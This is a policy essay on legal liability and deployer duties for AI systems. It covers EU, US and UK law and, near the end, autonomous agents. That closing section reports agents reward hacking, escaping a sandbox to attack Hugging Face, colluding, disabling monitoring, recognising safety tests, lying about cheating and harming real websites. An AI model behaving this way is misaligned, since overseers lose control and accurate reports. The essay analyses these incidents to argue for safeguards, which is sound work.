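Insurers can cover an AI system without understanding how it reaches each answer, provided they can measure a stable error rate. Life insurers set premiums in a similar way, using death rates among similar people without knowing why a particular customer will die. The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for AI performance since 2018, basing its terms on tests of the model. Armilla, a start-up, began offering policies through Lloyd's of London in 2025 that pay when an AI system performs worse than expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%.

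An error rate measured last year may not hold after an update or at a hospital with different patients. An insurer can deal with this by making cover depend on local validation, regular error counts and notice of new versions. The insurer would then need the same contract terms as the hospital, and would have more power than a small hospital to demand them.

Errors are harder to insure when many hospitals share a model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance in any year of a $2 million claim. If the hospitals' errors are independent, the insurer can expect ten claims a year, totaling $20 million, and the total would exceed $40 million less than once in 500 years. If all 1,000 use the same model and a bad update would cause claims at all of them at once, the average cost is still $20 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $2 billion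 in the other. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses from one AI provider's mistake.

An insurer can limit its exposure to any one model by capping the total it pays out for that model, but this leaves hospitals uninsured in the disaster they most need cover for. It could also favor customers who use different models, although a hospital cannot easily tell whether two products rely on the same one. Developers would have to tell buyers and insurers which model each product uses.

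Insurers may also do less to improve safety than their interest in avoiding claims suggests. In a 2021 study for the Royal United Services Institute, Jamie MacColl, Jason Nurse and James Sullivan found that cyber insurance had done little to improve customers' security. Insurers lacked good data on which precautions worked, and competition had discouraged them from asking much of customers. AI insurers start with even less data, and a hospital could leave a demanding insurer for one that requires less.

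## Laws that place duties on deployers

Legislatures have started to give deployers duties that apply before anyone gets hurt. These duties do not depend on bargaining power, and a hospital cannot opt out of them the way it can leave an insurer that demands too much testing. The EU AI Act contains the most detailed set, although most of its deployer duties do not apply yet.

### Which systems the EU Act covers, and from when

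The Act's main deployer duties cover only "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone tools, such as those that screen job applicants, assess claims for public benefits, score people's credit or triage emergency patients. Others are part of products that already need an independent safety assessment under EU law, including many medical devices. The deterioration tool would probably count as a medical device.

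The duties for stand-alone systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved that date to December 2, 2027, and set August 2, 2028 as the date for AI in products. The reason given in its preamble is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on July 24 and took effect three days later, less than a week before the original deadline.

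Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers copies sold after those dates. If the company first sells its tool in 2027 and a hospital buys a copy in 2030, neither has to meet the high-risk duties as long as the design has not changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on August 2, 2030. It is unclear whether routine retraining on new data would count as a significant change, although retraining can alter which patients a tool misses.

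Since February 2025, every deployer has had to attend to its staff's AI literacy, whatever the risk level of its AI system. The Omnibus softened this duty. Deployers must now take measures to support literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The change may do little harm where automation bias is the main danger, since the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial still did worse when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

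### The duties in Article 26

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out most of the deployer's duties. The table applies them to the hospital case, as if the Act already covered the tool.

| Duty under Article 26 | What it could require on the ward | Who has to notice or act |
|---|---|---|
| Use the system as instructed | Keep the alert threshold within the range the company allows | Managers |
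| Assign competent human oversight | Train the nurses, let them act without an alert, and give them time to check patients | Managers first, then the nurse on every shift |
| Use relevant and representative input data | Make sure blood results reach the tool on time | Technical staff |
| Monitor the system and suspend it if it presents a risk | Look for missed cases of sepsis | Managers, partly from nurses' reports |
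| Report serious incidents | Tell the company and the authorities about the kidney damage | Whoever connects the injury with the missing alert |
| Keep logs for at least six months | Keep the record of the score of 64 | Technical staff |
| Tell workers about systems used on them | Nothing for this tool, but notice of one that assessed nurses' work | Managers |
| Tell people about decisions a stand-alone system makes or assists | Nothing for this patient, but notice to someone whose benefits claim a tool assesses | Managers |

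The duty to use a system as instructed falls on the managers, since no nurse set the threshold. What the duty requires depends on the developer's instructions. If the manual recommended 60 but allowed any setting up to 80, raising the threshold to 70 would not have breached this duty. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the system's accuracy and known risks, including its performance for particular groups where appropriate. A small hospital would therefore be legally entitled to some of the information it might have failed to obtain through negotiation.

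Human oversight is the duty that depends most on the frontline user's vigilance. The deployer must assign it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. A regulator could argue that two nurses on a ward meant for three lacked that support. But the Act sets no staffing level, and Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organize its own resources. The article also doesn't require the deployer to show that oversight catches errors. In the Commission's experiment, professionals followed a discriminatory model as often as a fair one, so a bank could appoint well-trained reviewers, comply with this duty and still discriminate.

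Developers have a matching duty under Article 14 of the EU AI Act to design high-risk systems so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. Overseers who are aware of the bias may still fail to resist it, and the nurse on the ward received no recommendation from the system, so had nothing to resist.

The duties on input data and monitoring depend more on the organization's own routines. A deployer must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, and it must monitor the system according to the developer's instructions. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed may create a risk, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities.

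However, Article 26 does not expressly require local validation before first use, and a hospital that never counts missed cases will have little reason to suspect a problem. The Omnibus now allows but does not require deployers to process sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, to find and correct bias if no other data would suffice and they meet strict safeguards.

Incident reporting also depends on someone noticing the failure. Serious incidents include serious harm to a person's health that an AI system causes directly or indirectly, so permanent kidney damage would qualify. But nothing on the ward that night showed that the tool had failed. If the hospital relies on nurses to suspect that the tool missed an alarm, it will miss most such cases. It would not need anyone to suspect a failure if it counted every case of sepsis, as a vetting committee would.

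The six-month minimum for logs is short compared with the time a lawsuit can take. A hospital could delete the score of 64 after six months and still comply with Article 26, unless another law or the purpose of the system required it to keep the record longer. The duty covers only logs that the system generates automatically and the deployer controls, so the hospital would not have to record scores that the tool never stored.

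Notifying workers and affected people doesn't depend on vigilance. It gives a benefits claimant a reason to ask questions, though it doesn't make the system safer. Under Article 86, people affected by certain decisions can then demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If the system is opaque, a truthful explanation might be that the caseworker relied on a score and that nobody can say why it was high.

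Breaches of Article 26 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller companies face lower limits. Each country decides how far its public bodies can be fined, so a public hospital may face smaller fines than a private one.

### Rights impact assessments

Article 27 is closer to the vetting that some American hospitals do. Under the amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, certain deployers must assess a stand-alone system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm, how human oversight will work, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must also report the results to the national authority and update the assessment when any of these facts changes.

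An assessment like this would have flagged the decision to cut the night shift, because the cut changed how people oversaw the tool. But Article 27 would probably not have applied. It covers only stand-alone systems, and only when the deployer is a public body, a private provider of public services, a lender scoring credit or an insurer pricing life or health cover. A public hospital using a stand-alone triage tool in its emergency department would have to carry out an assessment, but a private employer screening job applicants usually would not.

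The assessment requires descriptions but no test results. An agency can comply by writing that a trained caseworker will review each recommendation, without measuring how many wrong recommendations caseworkers fail to catch. The Omnibus lets deployers reuse relevant parts of the data protection assessments they already prepare, and the EU's AI Office is to supply a questionnaire. These changes reduce paperwork, but an assessment made mostly of copied text could omit what is different about the system.

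### When a deployer becomes the developer

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the developer's much heavier duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The last is the easiest to do by accident. An employer that buys a general-purpose chatbot for writing emails and then uses it to rank job applicants has changed its purpose. The employer would have to meet the requirements for technical documentation, risk management and pre-market assessment that normally apply to a software company.

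The rule puts duties on the party that made the dangerous choice, but that party may know very little about the model. The Omnibus therefore specifies what the original developer must provide, including documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing, and it allows fines for developers that refuse. But a developer is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer with a developer's duties but without the information about the model that a developer has.

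For the regional hospital, the answer would depend on whether the company had foreseen the change. If hospitals could adjust the threshold on a settings page, moving it from 60 to 70 would probably count as ordinary use. Retraining the model on data from the hospital's own patients, as Epic advised its customers to do, is a harder case. If that counted as an unplanned modification, the Act would penalize a hospital for adapting the tool to its patients, which makes the tool safer.

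### How the new Product Liability Directive deals with opacity

Fines go to the state, so an injured patient needs a separate route to compensation. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives that patient new ways to prove a claim against the maker of an AI system. The patient must still prove that the system was defective and that the defect caused the harm, as strict liability normally requires, but courts can presume either point under certain conditions. The directive applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026.

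A patient suing the company behind the deterioration tool would first present enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as the log showing 64 and a doctor's opinion that sepsis had already begun. The court could then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, including its test results from small hospitals, and to present it in an understandable form. The court can keep trade secrets confidential during the case, but secrecy alone is not enough reason to withhold them. If the company fails to disclose the required evidence, the court must presume the tool was defective.

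Disclosure addresses secrecy but not a model that even its maker cannot explain, so the directive adds another presumption. If the patient still faces "excessive difficulties" because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. Uncertainty about what happened inside the model then counts against the company that built it instead of the injured patient. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by proving that its tool would have alerted the nurses at the recommended threshold.

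The court can also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or plainly malfunctioned in ordinary use. The AI Act's design rules should count as mandatory safety rules, so delaying them until 2028 for AI in products also delays one way for the patient to obtain this presumption. When a product exists to prevent damage, as a safety alarm does, a court must consider any failure to prevent it in deciding whether the product was defective. A sepsis alarm's failure to sound is therefore evidence of a defect even if the software ran exactly as written.

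The company could not avoid this liability with a license term like HeartWise's, because the directive forbids contracts that limit what a maker owes the injured person. If a defect in the tool and the hospital's higher threshold together caused the injury, the company would still owe the patient the full amount, but it could seek a contribution from the hospital under national law.

### Whom the directive leaves out

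The directive mostly places liability on developers, importers and others in the supply chain. A hospital becomes liable as a manufacturer if it builds a tool for its own use, or if it substantially modifies someone else's tool outside the maker's control and then puts it into service. A hospital that buys a tool and uses it badly is not liable as a manufacturer, so a patient who blames the threshold or the night staffing still has to prove negligence under national law, without the directive's presumptions.

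The directive also covers only death, personal injury, property damage and data loss, and it excludes property and data used only for work. A person who loses a job or a benefit because of an AI system cannot claim compensation for that loss under it. The directive also keeps a defense for developers, who escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Makers of opaque models may be tempted to use this defense, but it should not succeed merely because nobody can interpret the model, since testing can reveal a high error rate without explaining it.

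EU countries have to write the directive into their own laws, and many were late. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) found in September that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had published draft laws, and the other 12 had not. Until a country passes its law, a patient there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

National versions of the directive also differ. Finland will not let makers argue in their defence that the defect was undiscoverable, and both Finland and Sweden propose to drop the word "excessive" from the test for difficulties of proof. Dropping the word would help people injured by opaque systems, but Lanphear and colleagues question whether the directive allows it.

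### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The European Commission proposed a companion law in 2022 to help with negligence claims, including those against deployers. In February 2025 it announced that it saw no prospect of agreement, and EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the formal notice of withdrawal to October 6, 2025.

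Under a version that the Council of the European Union (2024) had circulated, updated to match the AI Act, a court could order the deployer of a high-risk system to hand over evidence, even before the injured person had decided whether to sue. If a defendant disobeyed, the court would presume the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. The Product Liability Directive allows disclosure orders only between the parties to a case, so a patient who sues the company alone cannot use it to obtain the hospital's logs.

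The draft would also have linked breaches of Article 26 to compensation. An injured person would have had to prove that the deployer ignored the instructions, used unsuitable input data or failed to monitor the system, and that the system's output, or its failure to produce one, led to the harm. The court would then have presumed that the breach influenced the system if this was reasonably likely. For example, if a hospital had fed late blood results into the tool for months, the patient would not have had to show what score the tool would have given with timely results, which may be impossible with an opaque model.

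This help would not have covered many cases involving frontline users, because the draft's preamble excluded harm from a "human assessment" when the AI had only provided information or advice. The stated reason was that people can trace such harm to a human act as easily as if no AI were involved. That is doubtful, because a caseworker who follows a score 55% of the time is plainly influenced by it, but nobody can tell which decisions it changed.

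Cristina Frattone argues in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) that courts could have narrowed the exclusion. In a case about the German credit-scoring company Schufa, the EU's highest court treated a score as an automated decision when lenders relied heavily on it. A judge could have reasoned similarly that an assessment heavily influenced by AI is not really a human one. Even so, patients in the hospital case lost less from the withdrawal than it first appears. They lost a right to see the hospital's evidence, but the presumption might never have applied to a nurse's decision.

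### Colorado replaces its deployer duties

In the United States, Colorado came closest to adopting similar duties. Its 2024 AI Act would have required deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk management program and assess each system's impact. The governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, weeks before those duties were to start. The 2024 law will therefore never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

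Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* reports that the new law drops the duty of care, the risk programs, the impact assessments and the annual reviews. Deployers must instead notify consumers before using a covered system in an important decision. If the system materially influences a decision against someone, the deployer must explain this within 30 days. The consumer can then correct wrong personal data and ask for "meaningful human review", as far as that is commercially reasonable.

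The replacement law moves much of the burden back to individuals. The 2024 law would have required organizations to look for discrimination before anyone complained. Under the replacement, a rejected tenant has to ask for a review, and an employee has to judge an output that may be opaque. A single reviewer can spot a wrong income figure on a rental application but sees too few decisions to tell that a system rejects too many applicants from one group.

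Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, though a lawsuit by x.AI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

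The state published draft rules in October and promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026) objects for the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that this promise isn't binding, and asks for at least 12 months to comply. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy groups want stronger rules.

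### California's rules and the autonomy defense

California has several narrower rules. Since October 2025, its employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, compared with the EU's six-month minimum for logs. A court or agency can also consider whether an employer tested its system for bias, so an employer that did not may find it harder to defend itself.

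From January 1, 2027, the state's privacy regulator imposes duties on businesses that use automated technology in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing or health care. They must give notice, answer questions about how the technology reached a decision and, with exceptions, let people opt out. But these duties apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. A business can avoid them by appointing a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, considers other information and has authority to change the result. This definition of human involvement is sensible in principle, but it also gives businesses a reason to add a reviewer who can be blamed for an opaque system's decisions.

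Another law, California's AB 316, has applied since January 2026. It bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada made a similar argument about its chatbot. The law does not make anyone strictly liable, so a hospital can still argue that it took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. Because the law covers anyone who used the AI, it applies to the doctor as well as the hospital, and it does not specify which of them is liable.

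### *Mobley v. Workday*

Hiring law gives people harmed by AI decisions a way around the system's opacity that medical negligence law does not. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and every company turned him down. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday, the software's developer, in 2023.

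Workday argued that it was not Mobley's prospective employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting applicants to its software. In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday had told the court that its software was involved in 1.1 billion rejections during the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

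Mobley's main claims rest on disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent. If a tool advanced 30% of younger applicants and 15% of equally qualified older ones, the older applicants could prove the disparity without knowing how the model worked. The defendant would then have to justify the practice, and opacity would make that harder, because it is difficult to show that a score is relevant to a job when nobody can say what produced it.

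The agency theory lets applicants sue the tool's developer as well as employers, who remain liable for discriminatory hiring even when they buy the tool from someone else. Individual recruiters play little part in the claim because it concerns a pattern across many decisions. To show that pattern, applicants need figures for everyone who applied, which only the employers and the developer have.

### Federal efforts to override state law

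The duties that states place on deployers may not survive federal pressure. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticized Colorado's by name. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill.

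Federal pressure can influence state laws without formally overriding them. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the administration's pressure among the concerns that led Colorado to reconsider its law. A national standard could spare deployers from following 50 sets of rules. But if Congress blocked state duties without enacting its own, deployers would answer mainly to courts, after the harm had occurred.

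### How Britain removes the driver from blame

Unlike the laws above, which all leave some responsibility with the frontline user, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relieves the driver of responsibility for some purposes. A vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching the road or the controls in order to step in. The government must set its safety standard with the aim of making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

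When an authorized vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and commits no offense through the way the vehicle drives. If it runs a red light, for example, the police cannot prosecute that person. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts.

The Act defines when the immunity ends. The vehicle must issue a clear request for the person to take over, called a transition demand, then allow enough time to respond and keep driving safely during that period. Ordinary responsibility returns when the person responds or the period runs out. Even then, the vehicle must be able to deal safely with a person who does not respond, for example by stopping. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had no such protection, because their autopilot disconnected when they most needed help.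 The Act would not have protected the safety driver in Tempe either, because that driver's job was to watch the road.

An authorized company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, takes over responsibility for how the vehicle drives. It must have enough money and expertise to keep the vehicle safe throughout the authorization. A regulator can demand information, impose fines, require changes or withdraw the authorization. The regulator also deals with offenses such as running a red light, so the company does not simply take on the driver's criminal liability. But withholding safety information or giving false information is a crime, and senior managers can also be guilty of it.

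Vehicles with nobody in charge on board also need a licensed operator, which must detect and respond to problems during the journey. A taxi company that runs driverless cars would be the deployer, and the authorized company would be the developer. An injured person does not have to choose between them, because under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 the insurer pays for injuries the vehicle causes while driving itself and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

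The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so courts have not yet tested the immunity. Likely disputes include whether a request was clear enough for a passenger wearing headphones.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The result was less clear-cut in an American case where a person and a machine shared the driving. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The system could steer and control speed, but the driver had to pay attention. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

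McGee settled with the families, but Tesla went to trial and blamed him alone. The families argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. Their expert also recovered crash data from the car's computer that Tesla had said it could not find, and the families used it in their case.

In August 2025 a federal jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the families' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla said it would appeal.

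The verdict shows that telling users to stay alert does not always protect a developer from liability if its product encourages them not to. The families needed six years, an expert and a trial to establish this. If a car defective under the EU's new directive had caused the same losses, its maker would have owed the families the full $129 million, and it would have been up to the maker to recover McGee's share.

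### Whether medicine or hiring could copy the British model

Britain can excuse the driver because authorization settles in advance whether a person needs to supervise the car. The car's records should show whether it was driving itself when it crashed. The regulator can judge the car against the familiar standard of a careful human driver, and compulsory insurance ensures that somebody pays. None of these measures requires anyone to explain the software's decisions.

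A few medical systems, such as LumineticsCore, could fit a similar scheme. LumineticsCore reads eye photographs without a doctor, and its developer already accepts liability. A law could authorize such systems for specific tasks and give clinicians immunity for errors they had no duty to check for. It could also copy that scheme's division between authorized company and licensed operator. The developer would be responsible for the model, and the hospital would need a license covering its thresholds, staffing and response to alerts.

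The deterioration tool would fail the British test, because the ward still relied on a nurse to notice what it missed. A car can stop if nobody responds to it, but a sepsis alarm can only alert someone else. Compensation would also be harder, because it is usually clear that a car has hit someone, whereas sepsis might have damaged the patient's kidneys anyway. An insurer that had to pay for every bad outcome on a monitored ward would be covering harm caused by the disease as well as harm caused by the tool.

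Hiring has the opposite problem. An employer can easily draw the boundary by letting software reject everyone below a set score and recording that no person looked. The employer is already liable for discrimination, whichever recruiter was involved. But a regulator would struggle to say what a careful and competent recruiter would have decided, because the employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job. A hospital, by contrast, eventually learns which patients had sepsis.

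Both fields could still adopt the British rule about supervision. A deployer that relies on staff to catch an opaque system's errors should have to show, by testing, that people in those jobs can catch them with the time and information they have. If the staff cannot, the law should treat the system as unsupervised and hold the deployer accountable for errors its staff had no realistic chance of catching.

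## Which deployer duties would reduce risk from AI agents

Requiring a deployer to show that its staff can catch a system's errors makes sense only if staff are watching, and often nobody watches an AI agent while it works. Suppose the regional hospital asks an agent to shorten its waiting list for scans. Overnight, the agent messages everyone on the list and removes those who don't reply. By morning the list is a third shorter, but some of the people removed still need a scan. The hospital cannot blame a nurse or clerk, because nobody approved the removals.

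### What changes when the system acts

An AI agent can meet its target in a way that defeats the purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to fix a failed physics simulation. The agent could loosen an accuracy check so that the run finishes, which would also hide the evidence of a problem. A scientist who did this would risk their career, but an agent has no career to lose, so the threat of liability can affect its behavior only through the people who decide what it may do.

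The deterioration tool could harm only the hospital's patients. An agent with internet access can also harm people who have never dealt with the hospital, such as the owner of a website the agent breaks into. These people have no contract with the deployer and may never find out that an agent was involved.

Tests before release also reveal less than they used to. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in 96% of cases. *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) describes OpenAI's finding that its newer models can often recognize a test and may then give the answers evaluators expect. A hospital that watches an agent do real work avoids part of this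 problem, which is one reason to place duties on deployers as well as developers.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in a supposedly closed environment. Agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. In an August investigation, METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

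Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions, according to DeBardeleben. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* puts the attack at roughly two and a half days, which is about five actions a minute. A person who spent 30 seconds approving each action would have needed almost 150 hours, so human approval of every step is not a realistic safeguard for agents working at this speed.

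In most incidents made public in 2026, the developer was also the deployer. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or using their own models, sometimes without the safeguards that customers get. Evidence about ordinary deployers, such as hospitals and banks, is therefore indirect.

The AI Security Institute is a partial exception, because it deploys models that other organizations built. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked "real people and organizations" during the institute's own hacking tests. But the agents' safeguards were switched off for these tests, and few hospitals would use an agent under those conditions.

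The closest evidence on everyday use comes from Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, which collects 3,607 complaints that people posted online about agents they were using. About 17% of the complaints involve destructive actions and about 7% involve unauthorized access. An AI classifier rated 79% of the incidents as negligible or minor and 121 of them, about 3%, as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and many come from sites that programmers use. They also can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, because people rarely post about tasks that went well.

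### Choosing the model

A deployer's first decision is which model to use, and models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often 20 models cheated in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

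If a hospital gave an agent 1,000 tasks like Gray Swan's, it could expect the agent to cheat on about 8 with the best model and 628 with the worst. Most hospital tasks are less likely to prompt cheating, so the real numbers would probably be lower, but the gap is large enough that a hospital would have little excuse for choosing a model carelessly. The developer's name is not a reliable guide to how often a model cheats. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, far less often than Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

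Small differences between models' cheating rates mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but Faisal reports a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Models also rank differently depending on the hazard. Google's newest models performed among the best in tests of indirect prompt injection, where a web page or document contains hidden instructions for the agent. A hospital whose agent reads emails from strangers might reasonably give those results more weight.

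Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models ranked first through fourth. None of this shows that the results are wrong, and Gray Swan publishes its data, but deployers would benefit from a second independent source of test results.

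Even a good choice of model leaves some risk. The AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks, and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Instructions can reduce cheating by AI agents, but they don't reliably prevent it. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when warned. A deployer whose only safeguard was the instruction "do not take shortcuts" would have a weak claim to reasonable care.

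### Limiting what an agent can reach

A shortcut does less damage when the agent has little access. The hospital could have let its agent message patients and suggest removals, while a separate program with its own rules decided whether to make each removal. The hospital could also have capped removals at 20 a night and kept each removed patient's place for a week in case of a mistake.

DeBardeleben recommends that the process that proposes an action not be the only one that approves and audits it. Controls should be stricter when an action could do more harm or would be harder to undo, so an agent that only summarizes records needs few of them. A hospital could widen an agent's access in stages, as it would a new surgeon's privileges.

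The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after agents used their internet access against real targets in a small number of runs. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents had received this access so that they would have the tools a real attacker would have. The institute tightened the access, added real-time monitoring and redesigned the tests before resuming most of them in the autumn. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

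Neither organization has shown how many incidents these changes prevented, but cutting off an agent's internet access prevents it from harming strangers' websites. The hospital's scheduling agent needs only the appointment system and a messaging service.

Barriers can fail against an agent with strong hacking skills. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw. Restrictions also make agents less useful, so managers will be tempted to loosen them when work piles up, much as the hospital raised its alert threshold. The law should therefore require deployers to have someone approve each increase in access and record the reason.

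### Records and detection

According to California's complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face days later, when Hugging Face told it. A deployer cannot stop harm that it does not notice, and an agent's victims may not know whom to contact.

The hospital would need a log of everything its agent did, including messages sent and records changed, and the agent should not be able to alter it. OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

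Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by having it read both the other model's actions and the text it writes while planning them. The AI Security Institute warns that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. If a deployer keeps only the agent's stated reasons, that record could explain little. A record of actions stays useful even if the model is opaque, because the hospital can see that the agent removed 300 patients from the waiting list without knowing why it did so.

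Somebody also has to read the alerts. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Staff would get about 109 alerts a day, only nine of them for harmful actions. A hospital that gave this job to an already busy nurse would again leave a frontline user to take the blame.

When agents work together, catching one failure may not be enough, because other agents may copy it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 34% when an AI reviewer had visibly rejected the cheat. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on new problems, compared with 32% of agents that had seen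 no earlier work. A deployer that finds a harmful shortcut should therefore remove it from any record its agents share and restart the agents that saw it.

### Prompt incident reports

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July an Anthropic model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

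Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes another case, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to work together on tasks. They were active there in May, and OpenAI appears to have known about it for months before the public did. If other laboratories and the AI Security Institute had known by June that agents were collaborating outside their tests, they might have tightened their own controls before July.

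After an incident, deployers should first warn the people affected, who may need to change passwords or correct records, and then tell the developer and a regulator. The report should not have to wait for an explanation of why the agent acted as it did, because finding one may take months or prove impossible.

A deadline that starts when a deployer discovers an incident gives the deployer a reason not to look for incidents. The Philadelphia delay included the time Anthropic took to notice. Regulators could weaken this incentive by starting the deadline period when a deployer with reasonable monitoring would have found the incident. Once it applies, the EU's Article 26 will require deployers to report serious incidents, but the harm in the Philadelphia case was probably too slight to qualify. A lower threshold for confidential reports would let regulators learn from such cases without publicly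 shaming whoever reported them.

### A named executive who can stop the system

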